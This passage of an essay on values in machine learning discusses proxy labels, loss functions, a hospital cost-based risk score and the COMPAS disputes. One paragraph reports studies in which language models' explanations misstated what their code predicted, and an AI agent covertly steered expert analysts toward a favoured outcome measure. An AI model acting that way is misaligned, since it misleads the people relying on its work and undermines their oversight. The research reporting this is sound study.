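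Johnson's constitutive argument is that even a virtue that seems epistemic, such as simplicity, can take on values from the world in which people apply it. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for both sexes. The trials had not accounted for average differences between men's and women's metabolism. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to affect their driving. Johnson says the original researchers wanted a simple account, and that it was simple because they treated men's bodies as standard.

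The Ambien researchers made a factual mistake about metabolism, and a scientist who cared only about truth would have had every reason to check. But that doesn't explain why the error lasted two decades. Nobody can check every assumption, and if researchers find it natural to skip the question of whether women differ from men, their idea of a simple theory already favours men.

### Assumptions about handwriting

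The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg replied to Johnson in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025, published in *AI and Ethics* the following April), using LeCun's digit recogniser as his main practical example. He agrees that learning requires assumptions, but points out that an assumption can simply be a belief about the subject. A chemist who expects all samples of a salt to form the same kind of crystal needs only one sample to support a conclusion about the rest. The chemist assumes this because crystals seem to behave that way.

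LeCun's group made assumptions of this sort about shapes. A small stroke or corner helps identify a digit wherever it appears, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. They built these assumptions into the network's architecture, the pattern of connections that limits what it can learn. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel and each unit connected to it. Their convolutional network slides one small set of weights over the whole image, so what it learns about a stroke in one place applies everywhere else. A patch of five pixels by five needs only 25 weights, however many positions it is applied to.

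Fewer weights also make it harder for the network to succeed by memorising. A network flexible enough to fit any set of labels would fit wrong labels just as well, so its success on the training images would be little evidence of how it would do on new ones. According to learning theory, if we pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training images from a class of rules that isn't too flexible, then given enough images, that rule will very probably do almost as well on new ones as the best rule in the class. LeCun's group gave this as a reason for keeping the number of weights small. The preference for simplicity here rests on a proof that limiting flexibility helps to secure accuracy, rather than on taste.

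The guarantee is only that the learned rule will be close to the best one in the chosen class, and if the engineers have chosen a poor class, even the best rule in it may be bad. Mathematicians have also proved "no-free-lunch" theorems, which imply that every learning method does badly in some possible situations. Ravit Dotan argued in 2021 that engineers therefore can't choose a method on accuracy alone, and that non-epistemic values are natural candidates to fill the gap. Sterkenburg thinks this conclusion is too hasty. The theorems show that the engineers need assumptions, but the engineers can choose ones they have reason to think are true of handwriting.

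He is also unconvinced that social values could end the search for a justification. If one asks for a reason behind every reason, as David Hume did about induction, perhaps nothing ultimately justifies the belief that tomorrow's 7s will look like today's. A commitment to equality or profit doesn't justify it either, because such a commitment doesn't solve Hume's problem.

Johnson's argument is still persuasive where the engineers lack knowledge. Many Europeans put a bar through the 7, and what people believe a 7 looks like depends on whose 7s they have seen. LeCun's group reported that the network made some errors on styles of writing missing from the training set. The theory's guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones. That assumption would be false for letters in a city with different immigrants, as it was for the clinic with more diseased cells. Sterkenburg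 grants that deciding whether Buffalo's letters are representative enough involves non-epistemic judgement. So does deciding to automate a job that people had been doing. He claims only that some of the choices in between have good epistemic reasons.

### How training counts mistakes

Among those choices is the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to shrink. For a digit reader the natural one is the share of images it gets wrong:

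$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i,w) \neq y_i\right]$$

As in the lending formula, $w$ stands for the weights, but $x_i$ is now an image and $y_i$ its correct label. The term in the sum is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Training shifts the weights slightly at each step, but a slight shift usually leaves the number of mistakes the same.

LeCun's group therefore used squared error, as in the lending example, and applied it to the network's ten outputs, one for each digit. Squared error changes smoothly, but a network with a lower squared error can make more mistakes. For example, suppose two networks each read two images of a 3, and only the outputs for 3 and 8 are counted, which should ideally be 1 and 0. Network A gives 0.55 and 0.45 for both images, so it reads both correctly, with a total squared error of 0.81. Network B gives 1 and 0 for one image but 0.45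 and 0.55 for the other, which it misreads as an 8. Its total is about 0.61, lower than A's even though it makes a mistake and A doesn't.

Squared error was used mainly because it made training possible. Sterkenburg counts this as a non-epistemic consideration, though he leaves open whether practical convenience belongs with the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. It seems very different from sexism in medicine. But both formulas also treat all misread digits alike, and a post office might consider some mistakes worse than others. A mistake in the first digit of a zip code can send a letter to the wrong part of the country, while one in the last digit may send it only to the next town. Someone who cared about delivery times could give the first digit more weight in training.

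This is Johnson's own example of the constitutive argument. A loss function is supposed to reflect how bad each mistake is, and no one can decide that without deciding what matters. Even an engineer who weights all mistakes equally has taken a position on what matters, perhaps without noticing.

The cell counter's developers could also put the nine-to-one ratio in the loss function, by making errors on diseased cells count nine times as much during training. A cell with a 0.10 probability of being diseased has odds of 1 to 9. The extra weight turns these into even odds, so a well-trained model would give the cell a score of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.50, this version would flag the same cells as an unweighted one with a threshold of 0.10. A reader who saw only the 0.50 threshold would wrongly conclude that the developers thought misses and false alarms were equally bad.

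Sterkenburg accepts much of Johnson's conclusion. Engineers can't turn a theory of learning into a working program without some non-epistemic choices, and he concedes that in practice it may be impossible to separate the learning algorithm from the decisions around it. He disagreed more firmly in an earlier draft, *Values in machine learning* (2024), whose abstract said that a general argument from underdetermination did not warrant calling the algorithms value-laden. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning and examines which values are legitimate.

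Sterkenburg's qualification matters for that question too. A complaint that the digit reader ignores European 7s is partly a complaint that the program gets some digits wrong, so the engineers should take it seriously even if they have no interest in immigrants. If every assumption were equally a matter of values, the complaint would be just one preference against another.

### Which reasons leave a trace

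So far "value-laden" has covered both why the designers made their choices and what could justify those choices. Ward (2021) separates these in *On "Value-Laden" Science*. A motivating reason is one for which a person acts, and a justifying reason is one that counts in favour of the act. In an example that Sterkenburg borrows from her, a politician votes to expand health benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company and will profit. He tells the public that the expansion will reduce inequalities in health care. That may be a good justification, but it isn't why he voted for the expansion.

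Ward thinks the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as a claim about justification. On that reading, it doesn't matter that the engineer who chose 0.10 was thinking only of round numbers. If a patient whose infection was missed asks why the threshold wasn't lower, the engineer can't give a satisfactory answer without comparing the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm.

Some philosophers have suggested that scientists could avoid relying on values by flipping a coin whenever the evidence leaves a choice open, and an engineer could try the same. In a later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward accepts that values need not motivate a choice made this way. But she thinks that a person who flips a coin has given up on justifying the result, and the choice may still do good or harm. LeCun's group chose the network's starting weights at random, within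 a range, and nobody has much reason to object, but people would have good reason to object if an engineer chose the threshold for a cancer test that way.

A reader of code can sometimes reconstruct a justifying reason, since it need not have occurred to anyone at the time. The formula for the threshold does this. Together with evidence about what the scores mean, it gives the ratio of harms that would justify 0.10, and people can then argue about whether that ratio is right. Motivating reasons are harder to recover, as Klenk's objection about design intentions would suggest, and usually leave a trace only if somebody writes them down. A careful programmer might replace the bare number with three lines:

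```
MISS_COST = 9
FALSE_ALARM_COST = 1
threshold = FALSE_ALARM_COST / (FALSE_ALARM_COST + MISS_COST)
```

The program would behave as before, but a doctor who thought nine was too low would know what to dispute. The names still don't prove that anyone weighed the harms. Perhaps the laboratory could recheck only a certain number of cells a day, and the programmer worked backwards from that number to a ratio that looked reasonable.

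The digit reader's code is ambiguous in a similar way. A reader can see that the network uses the same few weights all over the image. An engineer might have chosen this in the belief that strokes look alike wherever they appear, or to save memory. LeCun's group explained in their papers that they wanted to build in what they knew about recognising shapes.

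## A health-care score that predicted cost in place of need

LeCun's group trained its program on labels that recorded the digit somebody had written, which was exactly what the post office wanted to know. Hospitals rarely have labels like that. A hospital may want to know which patients need the most help, but its databases record bills, diagnoses and test results, but not need. Developers therefore use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that the program learns to predict in place of the thing they care about. Risk scores in criminal courts use re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending, and social media companies use clicks as a proxy for what people want to see.

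The best-known example of a faulty proxy label comes from a program that American hospitals and insurers bought to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) but did not name it. The news site Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

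### From benefit to need to cost

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who will benefit most. To find them, a hospital would have to know how each patient would fare with the program and without it, but it can observe only one of the two. Hospitals therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developers then used a patient's medical costs in the coming year as the measure of need, so a score meant to find the patients who would benefit most predicted costs instead.

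The program used the previous year's insurance claims, which listed each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the patient's doctor received background information and was asked to consider enrolling them.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

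Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial program works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted. They also had the hospital's medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores. But the scores were fair by the program's own target, which was cost. At the median score, Black patients' care later cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

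A simplified example shows how both results can be true of a program that has no data on race. Suppose patients in group A receive $2,000 of care a year for each chronic illness, while those in group B receive $1,500, perhaps because they live further from a clinic. Each person's spending stays the same from year to year, so the program can predict it from last year's bills. Care for a patient from group A with three illnesses costs $6,000 a year, and so does care for a patient from group B with four. The program gives both patients a score of $6,000, which correctly predicts their costs.

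More generally, if group $g$ receives $a_g$ dollars of care per illness, a patient with $H$ illnesses costs $C = a_g H$. A perfect prediction $R$ equals $C$, so the number of illnesses behind a given score is

$$H = \frac{R}{a_g}$$

The less is spent on a group's care for a given illness, the sicker its members must be to reach the same score. Improving the prediction can't fix this, because it already predicts cost perfectly.

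The program picks up the difference between the groups from the bills. If its only input were the number of illnesses each patient had, it would give everyone with four illnesses the same score, which would make it less accurate about cost and fairer about illness. This is consistent with experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), where biased labels did more damage in datasets whose other inputs gave strong clues to the protected trait.

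In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

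To estimate how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records, so anyone who saw the original 17.7% and didn't compare how sick the patients were would have thought the program favoured Black patients.

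### What the number was supposed to mean

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the vocabulary they developed to software. A construct is an abstraction such as social class, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. Measuring one requires choosing something observable and assuming a link between the two. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers mean what people take them to mean.

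Cost does badly as a measure of need on several of the checks that Jacobs and Wallach describe. One is whether the measure depends only on things that belong to the concept being measured. Need depends on a patient's health, but cost also depends on access to care. Another is whether the measure agrees with relevant facts that the program never used, and the patients' health at equal scores shows that it doesn't. The health score did pass the usual test in machine learning, which only checks whether a program can predict the same label for new patients.

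Jacobs and Wallach also find it suspicious that only 18% of the selected patients were Black, given that Black Americans have much worse health on average. This is weaker evidence, because Black patients made up an even smaller share of the records. Only the comparison between patients with equal scores shows that something was wrong.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* claims that a conventional validity check would have cleared the program, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the score is meant to measure use, but the program would fail the check if the score is meant to measure need, so somebody has to say what the score is for before anyone can test it. The hospital's program produced a forecast of spending, which doctors there took as a judgement of need.

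### What a reader of the code would have seen

The vendor's code is private, but somewhere in the part that trained the model there must have been an instruction to this effect:

```
target = total_cost_next_year
```

A reader of the code would have learned that the program ranks people by expected spending. The list of inputs would have shown that race was absent, which many readers would have found reassuring. Neither would have shown that average spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because that is a fact about American health care and not about the program.

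A well-informed reader might still have been suspicious, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. But the reader could not have told how large the effect was in this program, or whether the other inputs cancelled it out, without a measure of health from outside the program. Auditors who used only costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

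With such a measure, however, the code is not needed. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the artificial patient records that Obermeyer's group had released in place of the confidential ones. They converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error on average. But when they grouped patients by the features that predict illness, the score underestimated illness in the sickest third and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third. Scores there were too low for White patients as well, though a gap between the races remained. Fixing only the racial gap would therefore have left many sick people of both races with scores that were too low.

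### Changing one line

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

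| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program did best on its own label, but none did very badly on the others. The choice of program could nearly double the share of Black patients, but a buyer who compared the programs on accuracy might have thought it unimportant. In all of them, that share was well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses rather than predictions.

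The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the inputs and training procedure but predicting an index that combined cost and health instead of future cost alone. With that change, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

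### Whether cost was a reasonable target

UnitedHealth Group said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was correct, and according to the actuarial firm Milliman, most risk-scoring algorithms are likewise designed to predict costs rather than the burden of illness. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that spending forecasts can properly inform an insurer's prices and reserves but may be the wrong basis for deciding who gets extra care.

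The buyers' wish to save money is a stronger defence, but even a buyer who cared only about money would have had reason to predict avoidable cost. That label would also have selected more Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the purpose and call the choice of cost reasonable, but they also report that care management doesn't lower all costs. It mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on things like primary care and help at home.

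Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading" in a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The company said that the cost model was only one of many things hospitals were meant to consider, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The study tested this with data on who actually enrolled, and found that doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among people with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

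### Choosing labels since 2019

The study made label choice a standard topic in health research. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, use it as their example of a bias that developers can prevent by picking a better target. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, offer a way to spot a bad target early by estimating how much data a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. On 1,024 patients, their method found a clear difference between the Black and White patients whom a cost label marked as high-risk, and no significant difference when the label was chronic conditions. Such a difference is a useful warning sign, but its absence does not show that the label selects the patients who most need a nurse.

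Diagnosed illness is also a proxy label, because medical records leave out illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Coots and colleagues warn that a program trained on diabetes diagnoses will underestimate the risk in groups that rarely see a doctor, and they recommend including blood tests. In one simulation in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), an underserved group had about a third more cases than a model trained on the flawed records predicted. The model ranked patients within that group as well as one trained on perfect records, so a test of ranking would have missed the problem. The count of chronic conditions in the 2019 study may have the same weakness. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than one condition.

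Other researchers have returned to the hospitals' original question of who would benefit. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) followed patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients had meaningfully fewer acute care visits when teams contacted them according to predicted benefit rather than predicted risk. The benefit score tended to find people with a new diagnosis or a refused insurance claim, while the risk score found people with several established illnesses who were already often in hospital. The study compared cohorts without randomising patients, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the result.

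Even with a perfect forecast of benefit, a hospital would have to decide whether it owes more to the sickest patients or to those it can help most. Data can show what each label would do, but can't settle that question. If a nurse can keep a newly diagnosed diabetic out of hospital but can do little for someone with five advanced diseases, a benefit score would rank the diabetic higher and a need score would rank the sicker patient higher. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that there can be strong moral reasons to put those at highest risk first, and that benefit is much harder to estimate.

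One can also correct a label instead of replacing it. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) does this for the formula that sets payments in Medicare, the public insurance for older people. It estimates what members of minority groups would have cost if they had the same access to care as White patients, and uses that estimate as the target. An alternative version adds 5% of average spending. That figure needs a reason as much as Hillingdon's ten years does.

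Analysts now often ask a language model to write the prediction code, and may let it decide what the program should predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a related problem. Some patients in old records stayed well because they had received extra care, so a program trained on everyone will mistake them for people who don't need it. Under certain assumptions, training only on patients who did not get the extra care solves the problem. Without a hint, the newest models handled this suitably in 2% of their answers to the health-care task. In 40%, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it, so someone who read only the explanation could have misunderstood what the program predicted. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99 to 100% of answers across all the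 tasks were correct.

People may not catch such choices. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. If asked, those analysts would probably have given a sensible reason for their choice, and the questioner would have had to read the agent's instructions to learn that it had been told to favour that measure.

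## Risk scores in criminal courts

The doctors who received the hospital's cost scores did little to correct them. Judges in American criminal courts also receive scores. Pretrial hearings last two to five minutes, according to Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. In that time a judge has to predict whether a defendant will flee or be arrested again, and choose between jail and some form of release.

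The best-known of these scores come from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, a program sold by a company then called Northpointe. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Each defendant gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risks of re-offending, violence and failing to appear in court. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High".

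### What "high risk" stands for

Northpointe's guide for practitioners described the main score as a prediction of "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". But nobody has a list of all the offences people commit. When the company tested COMPAS in 2009, it counted arrests that involved fingerprints, a charge and a court filing, so people who reoffended without being caught were counted as not reoffending. "Risk" therefore means the risk of a recorded re-arrest, which is a proxy label for crime, much as cost was a proxy label for need.

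Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 40% of released defendants commit another crime. If the police arrest three-quarters of these offenders in one neighbourhood and half in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would give higher scores in the first neighbourhood, and a judge who took "risk" to mean danger would think its residents were more dangerous.

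A "high" rating also doesn't specify how likely a defendant is to re-offend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, and estimated that 61.2% of men rated high-risk re-offended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward didn't use it. Only 20% of defendants rated medium or high risk for violence were arrested for a new violent crime within two years, so a judge who took those labels to mean that a defendant would probably hurt someone would usually have been wrong.

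### The dispute of 2016

ProPublica had obtained the Broward scores from 2013 and 2014 under Florida's open-records law and matched them to later arrests by name and date of birth. It counted both "Medium" and "High" scores as predictions of re-offending, because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

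| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated medium or high risk. Northpointe's researchers replied that July with the kind of comparison in the third row. Defendants rated medium or high risk were arrested again about equally often in both groups, so the rating meant much the same thing regardless of race.

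Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced a flaw in the data to how ProPublica assembled its two-year sample. ProPublica applied the two-year cut-off only to people without a new arrest, so it kept too many people with one. This made re-offending look more common than it was and raised the figures in the third row. It had little effect on the first two rows, because each covers only people with the same outcome.

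### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe and ProPublica used different meanings of "fair", and arithmetic shows that a score can rarely satisfy both. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested again, and that a program correctly flags 300 of those 500, or 60%, as risky. If 60% of all its flags are correct, it must have flagged 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 defendants who will not be arrested again.

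In another group of 1,000 people, 300 will have a new arrest. If both of the program's success rates stay at 60%, it correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 120. Those 120 are only 17% of the 700 people who will have no new arrest.

In general, let $p$ be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who will have a new arrest. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the program flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct. Correct flags then make up $p \times \text{TPR}$ of the group. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people with no new arrest, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

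$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017. If two groups have different base rates, a program can't give them the same PPV, TPR and FPR unless it produces no false positives. In the example, the program could equalise the FPRs at 17% and keep the PPV at 60%, but only by flagging 26% of the people later arrested in the first group and 60% in the second.

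In ProPublica's data, the base rates were about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. Suppose COMPAS had met Northpointe's standard, with a PPV of 61% for both groups, and had also caught the same share of re-arrests in each, with a TPR of 63%. These are the rates ProPublica found for all defendants together. The false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported therefore follows from the difference in recorded re-arrests, and any program of similar accuracy that met Northpointe's standard would have produced it.

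The gap can still do harm. If part of the difference in re-arrests comes from heavier policing, the equation carries that difference into the scores of people who have done nothing further wrong. A court could even out the false positives by requiring a higher score before labelling Black defendants high-risk, but two people with the same score would then get different labels because of their race. Johnson treats these disputes as new versions of the argument from inductive risk, since choosing between measures of fairness partly means choosing who should bear the mistakes.

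### Decisions on the way to a score

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that the makers of risk-scoring tools have to make trade-offs that reflect values, and that these trade-offs can have very unequal effects on people's lives. He draws on the concept of epistemic risk, which extends inductive risk to the other points in an inquiry where people can make mistakes.

The value judgments in a risk score begin with how the problem is framed. A county that wants more defendants to turn up in court can predict who will miss a hearing, or it can send everyone a reminder. If it chooses prediction, someone has to define the outcome to predict and pick the records used to build the score, which may come from a place with different policing. A score that predicts any new arrest treats shoplifting and armed robbery alike, while one that predicts only violence has to be built from far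 fewer cases.

COMPAS's inputs include education and whether a defendant has a job. These may help to predict arrest, but using them counts poverty against people. The developers also have to balance the kinds of error, with the results just described, and decide how to present the score. Three coloured bands are easier to use in a two-minute hearing than a probability, but they hide the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 7.

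In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin points out that developers make such choices "in the absence of law", although the choices involve judgements about equality and the purpose of punishment. A legislature may never discuss whether unemployment should raise a defendant's risk score, even if it would debate at length whether unemployment should lengthen a sentence.

Some of the choices are easy to see in the checklist that Kentucky used for bail from March 2011 to mid-2013, reproduced in full in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Its twelve questions give a score from 0 to 24. A defendant gets seven points for having another case pending, and two for lacking a verified local address or having lived in the area for less than a year. Previous misdemeanor convictions also add two points. Like Hillingdon's housing rule, the checklist favours people who have stayed in one place, but its stated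 purpose is to predict whether defendants will come to court and stay out of trouble.

### Loomis and the secret formula

COMPAS was much harder to inspect than Kentucky's checklist. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that Northpointe's secrecy made his sentence unlawful, because he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

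The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, even if he couldn't see how the program weighed them. But it held that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have raised questions about how they classify minority offenders. The warning may make judges more cautious, but it includes no guidance on how much to discount a high score.

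In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues tried to infer parts of the formula from scores in the Broward data. They looked for the lowest scores at each age, assuming that these belonged to people whose criminal history added nothing. These scores formed a curve, although the company's description implied a straight-line relationship between age and score. After the researchers subtracted the curve, the remainder of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

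This contradicted another of ProPublica's findings. Using a statistical model, ProPublica had estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests. Rudin's group thought the model treated age too simply. If scores fall steeply in early adulthood and Black defendants are younger on average, some of the effect of age can look like an effect of race. The group's own reconstruction also relied on assumptions, and they lacked most of the questionnaire answers. They found signs that many scores might have been miscalculated, but couldn't be sure without the formula.

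Publishing the formula would have settled these points. Anyone could have checked how it used age and whether it used race, and a defendant who found a wrong answer on his form could have worked out how much it raised his score. ProPublica, however, calculated the error rates from court records, without seeing any code. The formula also could not have shown which of the two kinds of fairness a court should prefer, or how many crimes never led to an arrest.

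The law on disclosure varies from place to place. The Loomis ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. A 2019 Idaho law opens the workings of pretrial tools to public inspection and bars their makers from claiming trade secrets. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so it might not cover a score built on criminal records.

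A survey cited in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) found that every US state used a risk-scoring tool somewhere in its criminal justice system. Alabama, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Illinois are among the states that use them at sentencing, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023).

### What judges did with the scores in Virginia

Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, along with recommendations they could ignore. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a score below a cut-off came with a recommendation against prison or jail. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

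*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used the cut-offs to compare nonviolent offenders with almost the same score. Those just below the line were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. Yet judges gave an alternative to prison or jail to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one.

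To estimate the overall effect, the researchers also compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after scoring began. Among nonviolent offenders, the total use of prison and jail did not change. Punishment shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones. That shift should have reduced crime if judges learned something new about risk from the scores, but the study found no robust evidence of a reduction.

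One reason was the defendant's age. Young people re-offend more, so youth raised the score, but courts have long given young defendants lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It rose by 4. In the published version of the study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures from the recommendations as systematic and suggest that judges were pursuing other objectives. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction but think that other things also matter in a sentence.

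Some departures are harder to justify. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the scores widened the gap between Black and white defendants, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. But the gap widened in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

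For sex offenders, the tool could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, because they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime.

### The same advice in Kentucky

The idea of political protection is easier to test in Kentucky, where the advice to judges changed but the calculation of risk did not. Within a day of an arrest, an official would phone a judge and describe the case, and the judge would set bail within minutes. The official could tell the judge whether the checklist rated the defendant as low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but made no recommendation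 for high-risk defendants.

The cut-off was a political decision. About 90% of defendants counted as low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of scores below 14. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail and could pursue that aim without changing any questions on the checklist.

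Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change, with high-risk defendants as the control group. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

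Albright's explanation is that judges feared blame, and the recommendation let them share it with the legislature. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If judges had wanted only information, the recommendation should have made little difference, since most of them already knew the risk level. In support of Albright's explanation, lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognised as low-risk.

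In Albright's 2024 draft of the paper, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received similar treatment at the same risk level. The 2025 version drops the section on race, so this result deserves less weight than the main one.

Most of the difference arose because some judges followed the recommendation more than others, and much less of it came from individual judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. They may have expected it to protect them less in racially mixed places, where leniency may attract more criticism. But the pattern was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

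If every judge had followed the recommendation exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Anyone with the checklist and the defendants' records could have calculated the 3.3-point gap in advance.

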